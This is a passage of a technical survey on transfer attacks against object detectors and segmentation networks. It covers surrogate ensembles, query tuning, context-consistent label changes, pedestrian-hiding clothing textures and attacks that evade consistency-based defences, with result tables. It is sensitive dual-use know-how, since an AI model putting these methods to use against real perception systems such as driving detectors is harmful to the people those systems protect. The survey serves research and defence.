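The rule equalises the losses but not the gradients, so one detector can still dominate if its loss is more sensitive to pixel changes. EBAD also computes the balanced weights before the attack starts, and the losses may then fall at different rates. Some newer attacks on classifiers use the gradients instead. Wang and colleagues describe one of them, AdaEA, which adjusts the weights to reduce conflicts between the surrogates' gradients.

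Researchers still use loss balancing against detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to visible patches and updates each surrogate's weight during the attack. Each update subtracts a small multiple of the surrogate's loss from its weight, so the weight falls fastest for the surrogate with the largest loss.

### Pure transfer and tuning by queries

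EBAD can also adapt the weights to a particular target. It first submits an image perturbed using the balanced weights. If the attack fails, it raises or lowers one weight, computes a new image and tries again, keeping the change that gives the lowest loss on the target. This is no longer a pure transfer attack, because the attacker needs output from the target, and more than a list of labels, to compute the loss.

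Cai, Tan and Asif tested both versions on 500 VOC images with two to six objects each. For each image, they picked an object that the target detector had detected and a class absent from the image. The attack succeeded if the detector then reported that class in a box whose IoU with the object was above 0.3. The next table gives success rates in per cent for a budget of 10. The five targets are RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR, and the "pair" is Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

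| Surrogates | Queries | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | DETR | Mean of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN alone | 0 | 74.7 | – | 31.3 | 10.6 | 28.7 |
| Pair, equal weights | 0 | 27.9 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Pair, balanced | 0 | 71.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 27.9 |
| Pair, equal weights, then tuned | Up to 5 | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 24.2 |
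| Pair, balanced, then tuned | Up to 5 | 86.0 | 96.9 | 53.2 | 29.0 | 48.7 |

Without queries, balancing Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 instead of weighting them equally nearly tripled the pair's success. But this only brought the pair to about the level of Faster R-CNN alone, so adding YOLOv3 had no clear benefit. The balanced pair did slightly better than Faster R-CNN alone on Libra R-CNN and DETR and slightly worse on the other three targets.

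The large gain comes from combining balanced weights with queries. Part of this gain may come from having more attempts, since an image counts as a success if any attempt works. Varying the weights at random with the same number of queries would show how much the search contributes.

Larger budgets raised the success rates on all five targets. At a budget of 30, the balanced pair reached 48.8% on RetinaNet without queries and 78.9% with them. On DETR, it reached 29.2% without queries and 58.8% with them. COCO images were harder to attack. At a budget of 10, the balanced pair averaged 16.0% on them without queries and 30.6% with up to five queries.

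Balancing also helped when Deformable DETR replaced YOLOv3 as the second surrogate. At a budget of 20, it raised success on RetinaNet from 10.6% to 47.2% and on DETR from 12.0% to 26.5%, again without queries.

Adding FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD to the pair raised the mean success rate on the five targets from 48.7% to 67.7%, and most of the gain came from the first two. The rate rose most on DETR, from 29.0% to 53.2%. All these runs used up to five queries, so they don't show how much a larger ensemble helps when the attack relies on transfer alone. LGP's combination of three backbones is better evidence for that, although its perturbations may also have been larger.

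### Several segmentation surrogates

Weight balancing matters less for segmentation, because all the surrogates here use cross-entropy and have losses of similar size. Cai, Tan and Asif started with an FCN and added up to five other networks, all with ResNet-50 backbones. The attacks in the table are untargeted, with a budget of 8, and both target models have ResNet-101 backbones. Scores are mIoU (%).

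| Attack | Queries | Cityscapes, PSPNet | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 | VOC, PSPNet | VOC, DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.28 | 77.12 | 78.47 | 78.70 |
| Dynamic scaling, one surrogate (DeepLabV3) | 0 | 7.97 | 7.11 | 12.32 | 13.64 |
| FCN alone | 0 | 6.92 | 10.13 | 38.51 | 38.66 |
| Two surrogates | 0 | 8.32 | 8.74 | 35.47 | 35.31 |
| Six surrogates | 0 | 4.91 | 4.84 | 24.28 | 24.63 |
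| Six surrogates, weights tuned | 20 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 18.07 | 17.61 |

On VOC, each increase in the number of surrogates improves pure transfer, but on Cityscapes the FCN surrogate alone causes most of the drop in the targets' performance. The study's main comparison doesn't show this because its single-surrogate baselines use PSPNet and DeepLabV3, which leave the ResNet-101 targets above 21%.

Dynamic scaling, which resizes the image at every step, uses only one surrogate but beats an attack that uses six surrogates and 20 queries on VOC. Its VOC scores exactly match those in the 2021 paper by Gu and colleagues, although the clean scores of the targets differ. The scores were therefore probably copied from that paper, and the networks may have had different weights. Dynamic scaling might also improve an ensemble attack, but the study did not combine the two.

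The surrogates' backbone also made a large difference. In the attack without queries, replacing all six ResNet-50 backbones with ResNet-101 cut the PSPNet score on VOC from 24.28% to 12.49%.

Targeted attacks relied much more on queries. The attack had to turn the largest region in a Cityscapes scene, often the road, into the class to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability there. On the PSPNet with ResNet-101, the attack changed 10.2% of the region's pixels to the chosen class with one surrogate and 23.9% with five. Tuning the weights of those five with 20 queries raised the share to 69.1%.

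Using more surrogates also takes more time and memory. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, computing an image for each query took about half a second with two detectors and one second with five. For the larger segmentation images, it took 2.5 and 5.5 seconds, respectively.

### One perturbation for both tasks

An ensemble can also include detectors and segmentation networks. Cai, Tan and Asif used Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCN and UPerNet as surrogates, and tested the resulting adversarial images on RetinaNet and on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. In one example, the same perturbed image caused RetinaNet to detect a car as a traffic light and PSPNet to label the car's pixels as a traffic light.

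With a budget of 10, the success rate was between 60% and 70% on both tasks, measured in images for RetinaNet and in pixels for PSPNet. With a budget of 20, it passed 80%. These results include tuning by queries. Each task was scored separately, so the results don't show how often one image fooled both targets.

Perturbations made using only detectors had little effect on PSPNet, and those made using only segmentation networks almost never fooled RetinaNet. These results are consistent with the transfer between tasks that Xie and colleagues found with DAG, because their evaluation counted any loss of accuracy, while this test required a particular wrong label.

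### Starting from transfer and continuing with queries

*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents GARSDC, an attack that uses transfer only to find a good starting point. It first computes one perturbation on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and another on an SSD with VGG-16. A genetic algorithm then improves them using the target's scores. It copies parts of the better perturbation into the other, makes random changes and keeps the changes that improve the attack. Because an image has more than two million values to adjust, the algorithm works on small patches.

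The algorithm searches for changes that remove correct detections and produce false ones. Its perturbation budget is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255, and it can use up to 4,000 queries per image. The table compares it with PRFA, an earlier query attack, on COCO images.

| Target | Clean mAP | PRFA: mAP | PRFA: mean queries | GARSDC: mAP | GARSDC: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
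| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 3,500 | 0.04 | 1,837 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 3,570 | 0.16 | 1,838 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 3,220 | 0.23 | 2,691 |

The abstract reports a reduction in queries "by about 1000 times", but in the results the average number of queries over six detectors falls by about 1,000, which is less than a third.

The effect of the starting point depends on the target. Starting PRFA from the Faster R-CNN perturbation lowered GFL's mAP from 0.27 to 0.21, but raised YOLOX's from 0.28 to 0.31. GFL has a ResNeXt backbone, which is closely related to the surrogate's, while YOLOX has its own design. Starting GARSDC from both perturbations instead of one cut the mean number of queries from 3,037 to 1,838 on GFL and from 3,170 to 2,691 on YOLOX.

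A better ensemble can make most of these queries unnecessary. With five surrogates and ten queries, EBAD reduced the mAP of ATSS to 0.00. Cai, Tan and Asif don't give the perturbation budget for this test, and they took GARSDC's score from the GARSDC paper.

### Adding helper objects

Detectors learn which objects often appear together, so an object's surroundings can affect how a detector labels it. If an attack tries to get a bird labelled as a table but leaves the label of a second bird beside it unchanged, the rest of the scene doesn't support the table label. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) therefore also changes the labels of other objects, called helpers. Getting the second bird labelled as a chair makes the table more plausible.

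The attack takes three kinds of statistics from a labelled dataset: how often each pair of classes occurs together, how far apart such objects are, and how large they are. It then proceeds in steps:

1. Compute a perturbation that changes only the chosen object, and submit the image to the target.
2. If this fails, pick another object in the image as a helper. Draw its new label at random, favouring classes that often occur with the wrong class.
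3. If no objects are left, add a false one at a typical distance and size.
4. Compute a new perturbation for all the changes and submit it. Stop after success or after five helpers.

The attack makes at most six submissions and needs only the labels and boxes that the target returns, which it uses just to decide when to stop. It also needs a dataset with similar scenes. This requirement is modest because the co-occurrence statistics of VOC and COCO have an average correlation of 0.90 across their 20 shared classes.

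The experiments used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and included a control in which the helpers got random labels and positions. The table gives mean success rates in per cent over six targets, the five in the EBAD tests plus Deformable DETR.

| Changes to the image | VOC, budget 10 | VOC, budget 20 | COCO, budget 10 | COCO, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen object only | 17.6 | 28.9 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
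| Random helpers | 26.7 | 40.3 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Helpers that fit the scene | 29.2 | 45.7 | 17.6 | 30.4 |

Randomly chosen helpers account for between half and four fifths of the gain. They can't make the scene more plausible except by chance, so much of the benefit must come from something else, most likely that the attack with helpers gets several attempts per image. Choosing helpers that fit the scene adds another 2.5 to 5.4 points, which is the better estimate of what context contributes.

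EBAD uses a similar number of queries to tune its weights and does much better. On VOC at a budget of 10, it averages 48.7% across the five targets that both studies share, while the context-aware attack averages 27.2%. Poor balance may explain part of the difference, because the context-aware attack fixes Faster R-CNN's weight at four times YOLOv3's. If YOLOv3's loss is 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, it still counts 15 times as much after weighting.

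### Checking whether a scene makes sense

A defender can use the same regularities to detect attacks. If an attack makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, that label may conflict with the pedestrian crossing beside it. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, a defence that looks for such conflicts inside a Faster R-CNN.

SCEME connects every region proposal to all the others and to the whole scene. It learns four kinds of relation: between proposals on the same object, between different objects, between objects and background, and between an object and the whole scene. For each proposal, it records the region's own features and how the rest of the scene changes them. For each class, SCEME trains an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on records from clean images. When the detector labels a region "speed limit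 sign", SCEME gives the region's record to the auto-encoder for that class and flags the region if the reconstruction is poor.

The AUC was above 0.95 in most tests on VOC and COCO. The attacker had full access to the detector but changed only one object or background region, and did not try to avoid the check. The check could therefore still rely on the rest of the scene.

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane et al., 2022) uses a simpler check that works with any detector. It relies only on the list of detected classes and flags an image if two of them never occurred together in the training data. For example, it flags an image with a boat and a stop sign if no training image contains both.

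This check cannot detect that an object has vanished, because removing an object from an image whose class pairs are all permitted leaves only permitted pairs. SCEME partly addresses this with an auto-encoder for the background class. The simple check can also raise false alarms, because a clean photograph may contain two classes that never appear together in the training data.

### Changing the whole scene in one attempt

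The zero-query attack in the same study is designed to pass this check without feedback from the target. It uses the co-occurrence data and a table, prepared in advance, of how often attacks on the surrogate turn an object of one class into another. For each of the other objects, it picks the class with the highest success rate among those that occur with the chosen wrong class. It then computes one perturbation for all the changes and submits the image once.

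To make a model label a crosswalk as a boat, for instance, the attacker can also make it label the stop sign beside it as water. Cai, Rane and colleagues describe the resulting scenes as consistent by construction, but their published procedure checks each new label only against the chosen wrong class, so two of the other new labels could still conflict with each other.

The tests used 500 VOC images and Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate. An attack succeeded only if it gave the chosen object the intended wrong label and passed the check. The table shows success rates in per cent for a budget of 20. The last three rows cover a single-surrogate version of the context-aware attack.

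| Attack | Attempts | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1 | 35.2 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| Consistent labels | 1 | 87.4 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Consistent labels with the best chance of success | 1 | 88.2 | 44.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| Helpers added one at a time | 1 | 61.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 |
| Helpers added one at a time | Up to 3 | 77.6 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
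| Helpers added one at a time | Up to 6 | 93.0 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 |

One well-planned attempt does slightly better than three attempts with added helpers. At a budget of 10, it beats only two such attempts. Most of the benefit comes from consistency, and the table of success rates adds 1 to 4.4 points on the three targets. Preparing the table also takes a lot of work, because the attacker needs a new one for every surrogate and budget.

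Planning the whole scene also seems to help pure transfer more than adding a second surrogate does. Without queries, EBAD's balanced pair of surrogates reached 41.0%, 50.4% and 44.8% on the same three detectors at this budget, even though its images did not have to pass a check. The two experiments used similar images but may have differed in other settings.

The check clearly stops some attacks that use random labels. On the surrogate, these attacks succeeded only 30% to 37% of the time at any budget from 10 to 50, while attacks with consistent labels succeeded up to 92% of the time. If random labels fooled the detector about as often as consistent ones, the check rejected roughly 60% of those attacks at a budget of 20. On COCO, the same calculation gives about 30%. The rate may be lower there because COCO has many more training images, so fewer pairs of classes never occur together.

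Mild JPEG compression, at quality 95, also weakened the planned attack. At a budget of 10, its success rate fell from 23.2% to 15.6% on RetinaNet and from 27.4% to 15.2% on Libra R-CNN. Cai, Rane and colleagues still call it resilient to this compression because it compared well with the other attacks.

The zero-query attack assumes that the attacker knows the target's data distribution and uses the same classes and co-occurrence rules. Cai, Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. A defender with private training data or a different kind of check might therefore catch more of these attacks, but the researchers did not test this.

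More complex checks can also be evaded. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) attacks SCEME by changing the image until the detector gives the wrong label and the auto-encoders still reconstruct the region well. In most cases, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. The white-box version requires full knowledge of the check, while a second version trains a substitute for it. Both can target a fixed set of learned rules, whereas the patch check by Xiao and colleagues picks its patches at random and held up against attacks adapted to it.

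## Where transfer weakens: backbones, detector families, resolution and datasets

An unknown target may differ from the attacker's own model in backbone, detector type, input size and training data. Most transfer experiments change several of these together, so when an attack fails, it is unclear which difference stopped it. A few experiments change only one, or come close to that.

### Backbone

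In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation networks, which outline and label each object separately. All eleven models were tuned on driving scenes from BDD100K. They used PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16, and tested every model on each set of 1,000 perturbed images. The table gives mAP for six of the eleven models. R50 is ResNet-50, and Swin and PVT are transformer backbones. Mask2Former is a segmentation network that also uses a transformer after its backbone.

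| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN, R50 | RetinaNet, R50 | Mask R-CNN, R50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin | RetinaNet, PVT | Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 28.7 | 19.8 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, R50 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| RetinaNet, R50 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, R50 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 20.7 | 18.2 | 9.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 18.4 | 17.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 7.1 |
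| RetinaNet, PVT | 11.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 0.04 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin | 24.7 | 23.1 | 13.4 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 2.8 |

Perturbations from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN reduced RetinaNet's mAP by 92% when it had the same backbone, but reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone by only 47%. Changing the backbone therefore protected the target much more than changing the detector design did. Transfer to instance segmentation was just as strong, since Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 also lost 92%. But Mask R-CNN is a Faster R-CNN with an added mask output, so the two models are similar, and the study doesn't cover semantic segmentation.

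The other five models all have ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones. On average across pairs of different models, perturbations removed 88% of the target's mAP if both models had the same ResNet, and 79% if one had ResNet-50 and the other ResNet-101. Perturbations made on ResNet models removed 53% of the mAP of models with transformer backbones, and those made on transformer models removed 44% of the mAP of ResNet models. The study has no random-noise control.

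Perturbations do not always transfer well between models that share a backbone. Mask2Former shares its Swin backbone with one Faster R-CNN, but its perturbations lowered that detector's score only from 31.8 to 22.4. Although Mask2Former was a poor surrogate for every target, the shared backbone still seems to have helped a little, because the Swin Faster R-CNN lost 30% of its score while the other five detectors lost 17% to 20%. The TOG tests by Chow and colleagues are a clearer example, because perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 barely affected SSD, which has the same backbone.

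Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, varied the backbone and the rest of the detector separately. They built Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (a faster-training variant of DETR) with two convolutional backbones, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-T. For every target, perturbations from other detectors with the same backbone did more damage than those from any detector with the other backbone, even one of the target's own type.

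Sharing a backbone sometimes made little difference. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 had an average precision of 49.1% on clean COCO images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors lowered this to about 34%, and those from the three ConvNeXt detectors lowered it to 35–36%. All six detectors had undergone adversarial training and the perturbation budget was only 4, so the gap might be wider between ordinary detectors.

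### Comparing a detector with a segmentation network

Chen and colleagues use disagreement between models as a defence. It runs a detector and an instance segmentation network on the same image and counts the objects on which they agree. Two outputs agree if their boxes overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5, and their labels match. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two models' shares of matched objects, which simplifies to

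C = 2M / (D + S)

where M is the number of matches, D the number of objects from the detector and S the number from the segmentation network. Suppose the detector finds 10 objects in a clean street scene and the segmentation network finds 9, with 8 matches. The score is 16/19, or 0.84. If an attack makes the detector report 60 objects, of which only 2 match, the score drops to 4/69, or 0.06. The defence flags every image whose score is below a chosen threshold.

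This worked best with pairs of models between which attacks transferred well, though one might expect the opposite. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs and above 95% for most, and it reached 99.9% for pairs with ResNet backbones and related designs, where transfer was strong. Both models failed, but in different ways. For instance, an attack on Faster R-CNN caused that model to detect far more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did.

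Chen and colleagues attribute the lower AUC of dissimilar model pairs to weak transfer, which they think keeps the two models' outputs consistent. This reasoning is hard to follow, because if an attack disrupts the detector but not the segmentation network, their outputs should differ. A more likely cause is that dissimilar models agree less on clean images, which leaves a smaller gap between clean and attacked scores. Mask2Former, for example, outputs a very large number of objects even without an attack.

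The defence gets weaker when the attacker has both models and rewards agreement between them. The adapted attack uses the loss

L = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

where L_con measures how similar the two models' raw outputs are, and L_det and L_seg are their ordinary losses.

| Attack | Detector's mAP | Segmentation network's mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
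| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adapted attack still destroys both outputs, and it brings the consistency score about halfway back to its clean value. With β at 0.995, the AUC fell to 95%. The mAP scores in this test match those of RetinaNet with PVT and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, which have different backbones. The test therefore doesn't show how well the recommended pairs, which share a backbone, would resist an adapted attack. Those pairs might do worse if similar models are easier to push towards the same false output.

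Small attacks are also harder to catch. The AUC fell as the budget shrank, although smaller attacks also do less harm. At a budget of 4, Faster R-CNN kept 18.7 of its 30.2 points. An attack on a single object might escape notice because the score covers the whole image. If both models find the same 20 objects and the attack removes one from the detector's output, the score falls only from 1 to 0.97. In a road test, the defence flagged a printed stop sign that the detector missed at 20 and 25 metres, but one missing object lowers the score much more in a scene with few others.

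Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.9%, compared with 19% for RobustDet, a detector built to withstand attacks. The comparison is uneven because RobustDet doesn't flag images, and its 19% is meant to be the share of attacked images on which its output still matched the true labels. RobustDet is also a weak baseline. Li and colleagues, who call it AARD, found that its average precision on VOC fell to 0.7% under an attack with smaller steps, although its developers had claimed 41.5%.

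### Adversarially pretrained backbones

If perturbations mainly exploit the backbone, a more robust backbone should protect the whole detector. Earlier defences started from a backbone trained normally on ImageNet and applied adversarial training only at the detection stage. Li and colleagues started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table gives average precision (%) on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on clean images and under a white-box attack with a budget of 4. All three detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone.

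| Detector | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone: clean / attacked | Adversarial training, robust backbone: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone improved both scores for every detector, though all three still scored 13 to 14 points lower on clean images than with ordinary training. Under attack, the detectors scored within 2.5 points of each other despite their very different designs. Switching to a robust ConvNeXt-T raised the scores under attack by another 4 to 7 points.

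The training recipe also changed the optimiser and the backbone's learning rate, and both affected robustness. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, at an attack budget of 8, the robust backbone raised the score under attack from 19.0% to 29.0% with SGD, but only from 20.0% to 21.2% with AdamW. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth brought the AdamW result to 32.2%. Fine-tuning on detection data can evidently erase much of a backbone's robustness.

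These gains are against white-box attacks. The DN-DETR in the transfer tests, which had a robust backbone, still lost 13 to 15 points to perturbations from other detectors.

### Detector family

The BDD100K results suggest that moving from a one-stage to a two-stage detector does not by itself weaken transfer much. When both detectors used ResNet-50, perturbations generated on RetinaNet reduced Faster R-CNN to 0.34 mAP, almost as low as a direct attack did.

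Chow and colleagues' results allow the reverse comparison, between detectors of the same family with different backbones, and here sharing a family gave the attack no advantage. TOG perturbations from a YOLOv3 with Darknet53 reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 with MobileNet by 16% and that of Faster R-CNN by 18%. With the MobileNet version as the surrogate, mAP fell by 11% for the Darknet53 version and 12% for Faster R-CNN.

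*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) seems to find a stronger barrier between detector families. It presents a printed clothing texture that hides pedestrians from detectors. Unlike a small perturbation, the texture is visible, covers about 85% of the body and has no limit on how far a pixel value may change. It also has to work despite folds in the cloth and changes in camera angle. The texture's success rates therefore can't be compared with the mAP losses above.

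| Patch made on | Tested on | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05 |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90 |
| YOLO versions | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90 |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74.10–74.67 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to features shared within each detector family. But the backbones differ too, since the YOLO versions use variants of Darknet, while Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR use ResNet-50. Attacks still transfer strongly from Deformable DETR to YOLO, which differ in both family and backbone, so neither difference always prevents transfer.

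The low rates for Faster R-CNN also conflict with another result in the same paper. In its main comparison, a patch made on YOLOv2 succeeds against Faster R-CNN 79.24% of the time at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Plain white, grey and random patterns score about 6% in that comparison, so the lowest transfer rate, 3.81%, is no better than that of an unoptimized patch. Until someone resolves this conflict, the low rates are weak evidence that attacks transfer poorly between detector families.

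Attacks don't always transfer between detectors that share a family name, either. The patch from YOLOv2 lowered recall to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, but YOLOv12n, a later version built around attention, still detected 92.38% of the people.

### Resolution

*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (Gurbaxani and Mishra, 2018) reports that perturbations made to fool ImageNet classifiers had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet or Mask R-CNN, and attributes this to cropping and magnification. In one example, a perturbed photograph of a dog stopped fooling the classifier after losing one row and two columns of pixels.

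Their evidence is example images without score tables, and the explanation doesn't fit Faster R-CNN well, which crops the feature map rather than the image. Later attacks on classifiers, such as dispersion reduction, greatly degraded the same kinds of detectors. But resizing can still weaken a perturbation, and Chow and colleagues measured the effect.

They attacked two versions of YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, then tested the resulting images at other input sizes with the same weights, so only the resolution differed. The scores are mAP on VOC, in per cent.

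| YOLOv3 backbone | Images | 352 | 384 | 416 | 448 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet53 | Clean | 82.71 | 83.25 | 83.43 | 83.63 | 83.65 |
| Darknet53 | Perturbed | 25.26 | 14.93 | 0.56 | 11.02 | 12.16 |
| MobileNet | Clean | 69.98 | 71.13 | 71.84 | 73.10 | 72.72 |
| MobileNet | Perturbed | 33.41 | 20.61 | 0.43 | 15.62 | 19.16 |

Every change of size restores some accuracy, and shrinking restores more than enlarging. Even at 352 pixels, the two detectors lose 69% and 52% of their clean scores. Swapping the backbone protects them much better, and they then lose only 11% to 16% under the same attack.

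Chow and colleagues resized images in a way that favours the attacker. They used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies pixel values without blending them, because they found that it preserved the perturbation better. Enlarging an image this way keeps every original value, while shrinking it from 416 to 352 pixels keeps about 72% of them. A system that blends neighbouring pixels could weaken the perturbation further. In Gu and colleagues' segmentation tests, shrinking the image by a quarter was enough to undo most of a fixed-size attack on PSPNet.

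Some attacks transfer across input sizes much better than others. In the next table, the target is the same Faster R-CNN at several input sizes, and all perturbations come from the 600-pixel version. The scores are again mAP on VOC.

| Attack | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| TOG | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
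| RAP | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |
| DAG | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |

RAP loses most of its effect at any other image size, while TOG stays strong unless the image shrinks a lot. TOG's larger perturbation may explain this, but it can't be the whole reason, because DAG is more effective than RAP at 700 and 800 pixels even though it changes the image less. UEA, which makes its images at 300 pixels, kept the detector below 19% at every size tested.

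### Dataset

Many attack papers report scores on both COCO and VOC, but this doesn't test transfer between datasets if the surrogate and target are COCO-trained models in both cases. Switching to VOC images changes the photographs and the labels used for scoring, while the networks and their training data stay the same.

Differences between datasets' labels can by themselves change an attack's measured results. Each of VOC's 20 classes has a counterpart among COCO's 80, sometimes under another name, such as "sofa" in VOC and "couch" in COCO. An evaluator scoring a COCO-trained detector on VOC has to translate the names and discard boxes from the other 60 classes. If an attack makes the detector label a dog as a bear, the evaluator discards the box, because VOC has no bear class, and counts only a missed dog. If the wrong label is "sheep", which VOC includes, the evaluator also counts a false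 detection. An attack that fills an image with false kites and traffic lights would look milder on VOC than on COCO, because VOC has neither class.

A proper test of how training data affects transfer would train one design on two sets of images with the same classes, then try perturbations made on one network against the other. The DAG experiments by Xie and colleagues come fairly close. A perturbation made on a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC images from 2007 did far less damage to the same design trained on images from 2007 and 2012 than to the original network. But the larger training set contains the smaller one, and retraining changes the weights even when the data stay the same. A second network trained on the 2007 images from different starting weights would show how much of the gap comes from retraining alone.

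Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, isolated the effect of training data in a simpler task, where a classifier only labels a face as real or manipulated and outputs no boxes. They trained 60 classifiers, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. Four of the sets each contain one type of manipulation, such as face swapping or face editing, and the fifth combines all four. They tested each classifier's perturbations on all the others, which gave 3,540 surrogate-target pairs per attack.

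Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 8. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several methods. CW-EOT computes its perturbation on randomly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the image. The next table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the attack success rate with the other properties held fixed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
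|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9–25.8) | 13.5 (9.7–17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6–11.2) | 21.3 (16.4–26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7–4.7) | 19.0 (14.6–23.5) |
| Backbone type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7–5.8) | 7.1 (4.4–9.9) |

Training data mattered little under AutoAttack but a great deal under CW-EOT, so no single ranking of these factors holds for every attack. The pretraining result also complicates the backbone comparisons for object detectors. Two detectors with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained weights, so some of the apparent effect of the backbone may come from those weights.

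The effect of training data might partly have a trivial cause. A surrogate trained only on face swaps may classify an edited face as real even before the attack. CW-EOT stops changing an image once the surrogate classifies it as real by a set margin, so it might barely alter that face, and a target trained on edited faces would still detect it. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they can't separate the effect of different data from ordinary variation between training runs.

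### Average surrogates and the worst case

The same study shows that the average success rate across surrogates can be far lower than the rate at which at least one of them fools the target. A perturbation from another classifier succeeded 7.21% of the time on average with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. When Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least one other classifier's perturbation, using either attack, fooled the target, the average success rate rose to 96.37%. It was still 64.48% after they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated training images.

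The stricter test still allows the surrogate to share the target's pretraining, which was one of the strongest factors in the matched comparisons. It also gives the attacker 60 or 80 perturbed versions of each image, depending on the target, and only one has to work. If each of 60 independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, so a high combined rate doesn't require any single surrogate to be good.

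Mamede and colleagues therefore describe these rates as upper bounds. An attacker would have to guess the right surrogate for each image unless feedback from the target showed which version worked. The risk from one well-chosen surrogate probably lies between the average and the upper bound. So a low success rate from one arbitrary surrogate is poor evidence that a target is robust.

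## How an attack on a cloud vision service is measured

A cloud vision service runs on its provider's computers. A customer sends it an image and, for a small fee, gets back labels, boxes or other results. Researchers who attack such a service don't know its architecture, its training data, or how it resizes or compresses an image before analysing it. This makes it hard to explain why a perturbation transferred, and it can even be hard to tell whether it did.

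### Many labels and no fixed list

A laboratory classifier gives a probability for every class on a known list. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that Google Cloud Vision returns a list of labels whose length varies by image, with scores that don't seem to be probabilities, and that nobody outside Google has the full list of possible labels. *SoK* (2023) puts the number of possible labels in the tens of thousands.

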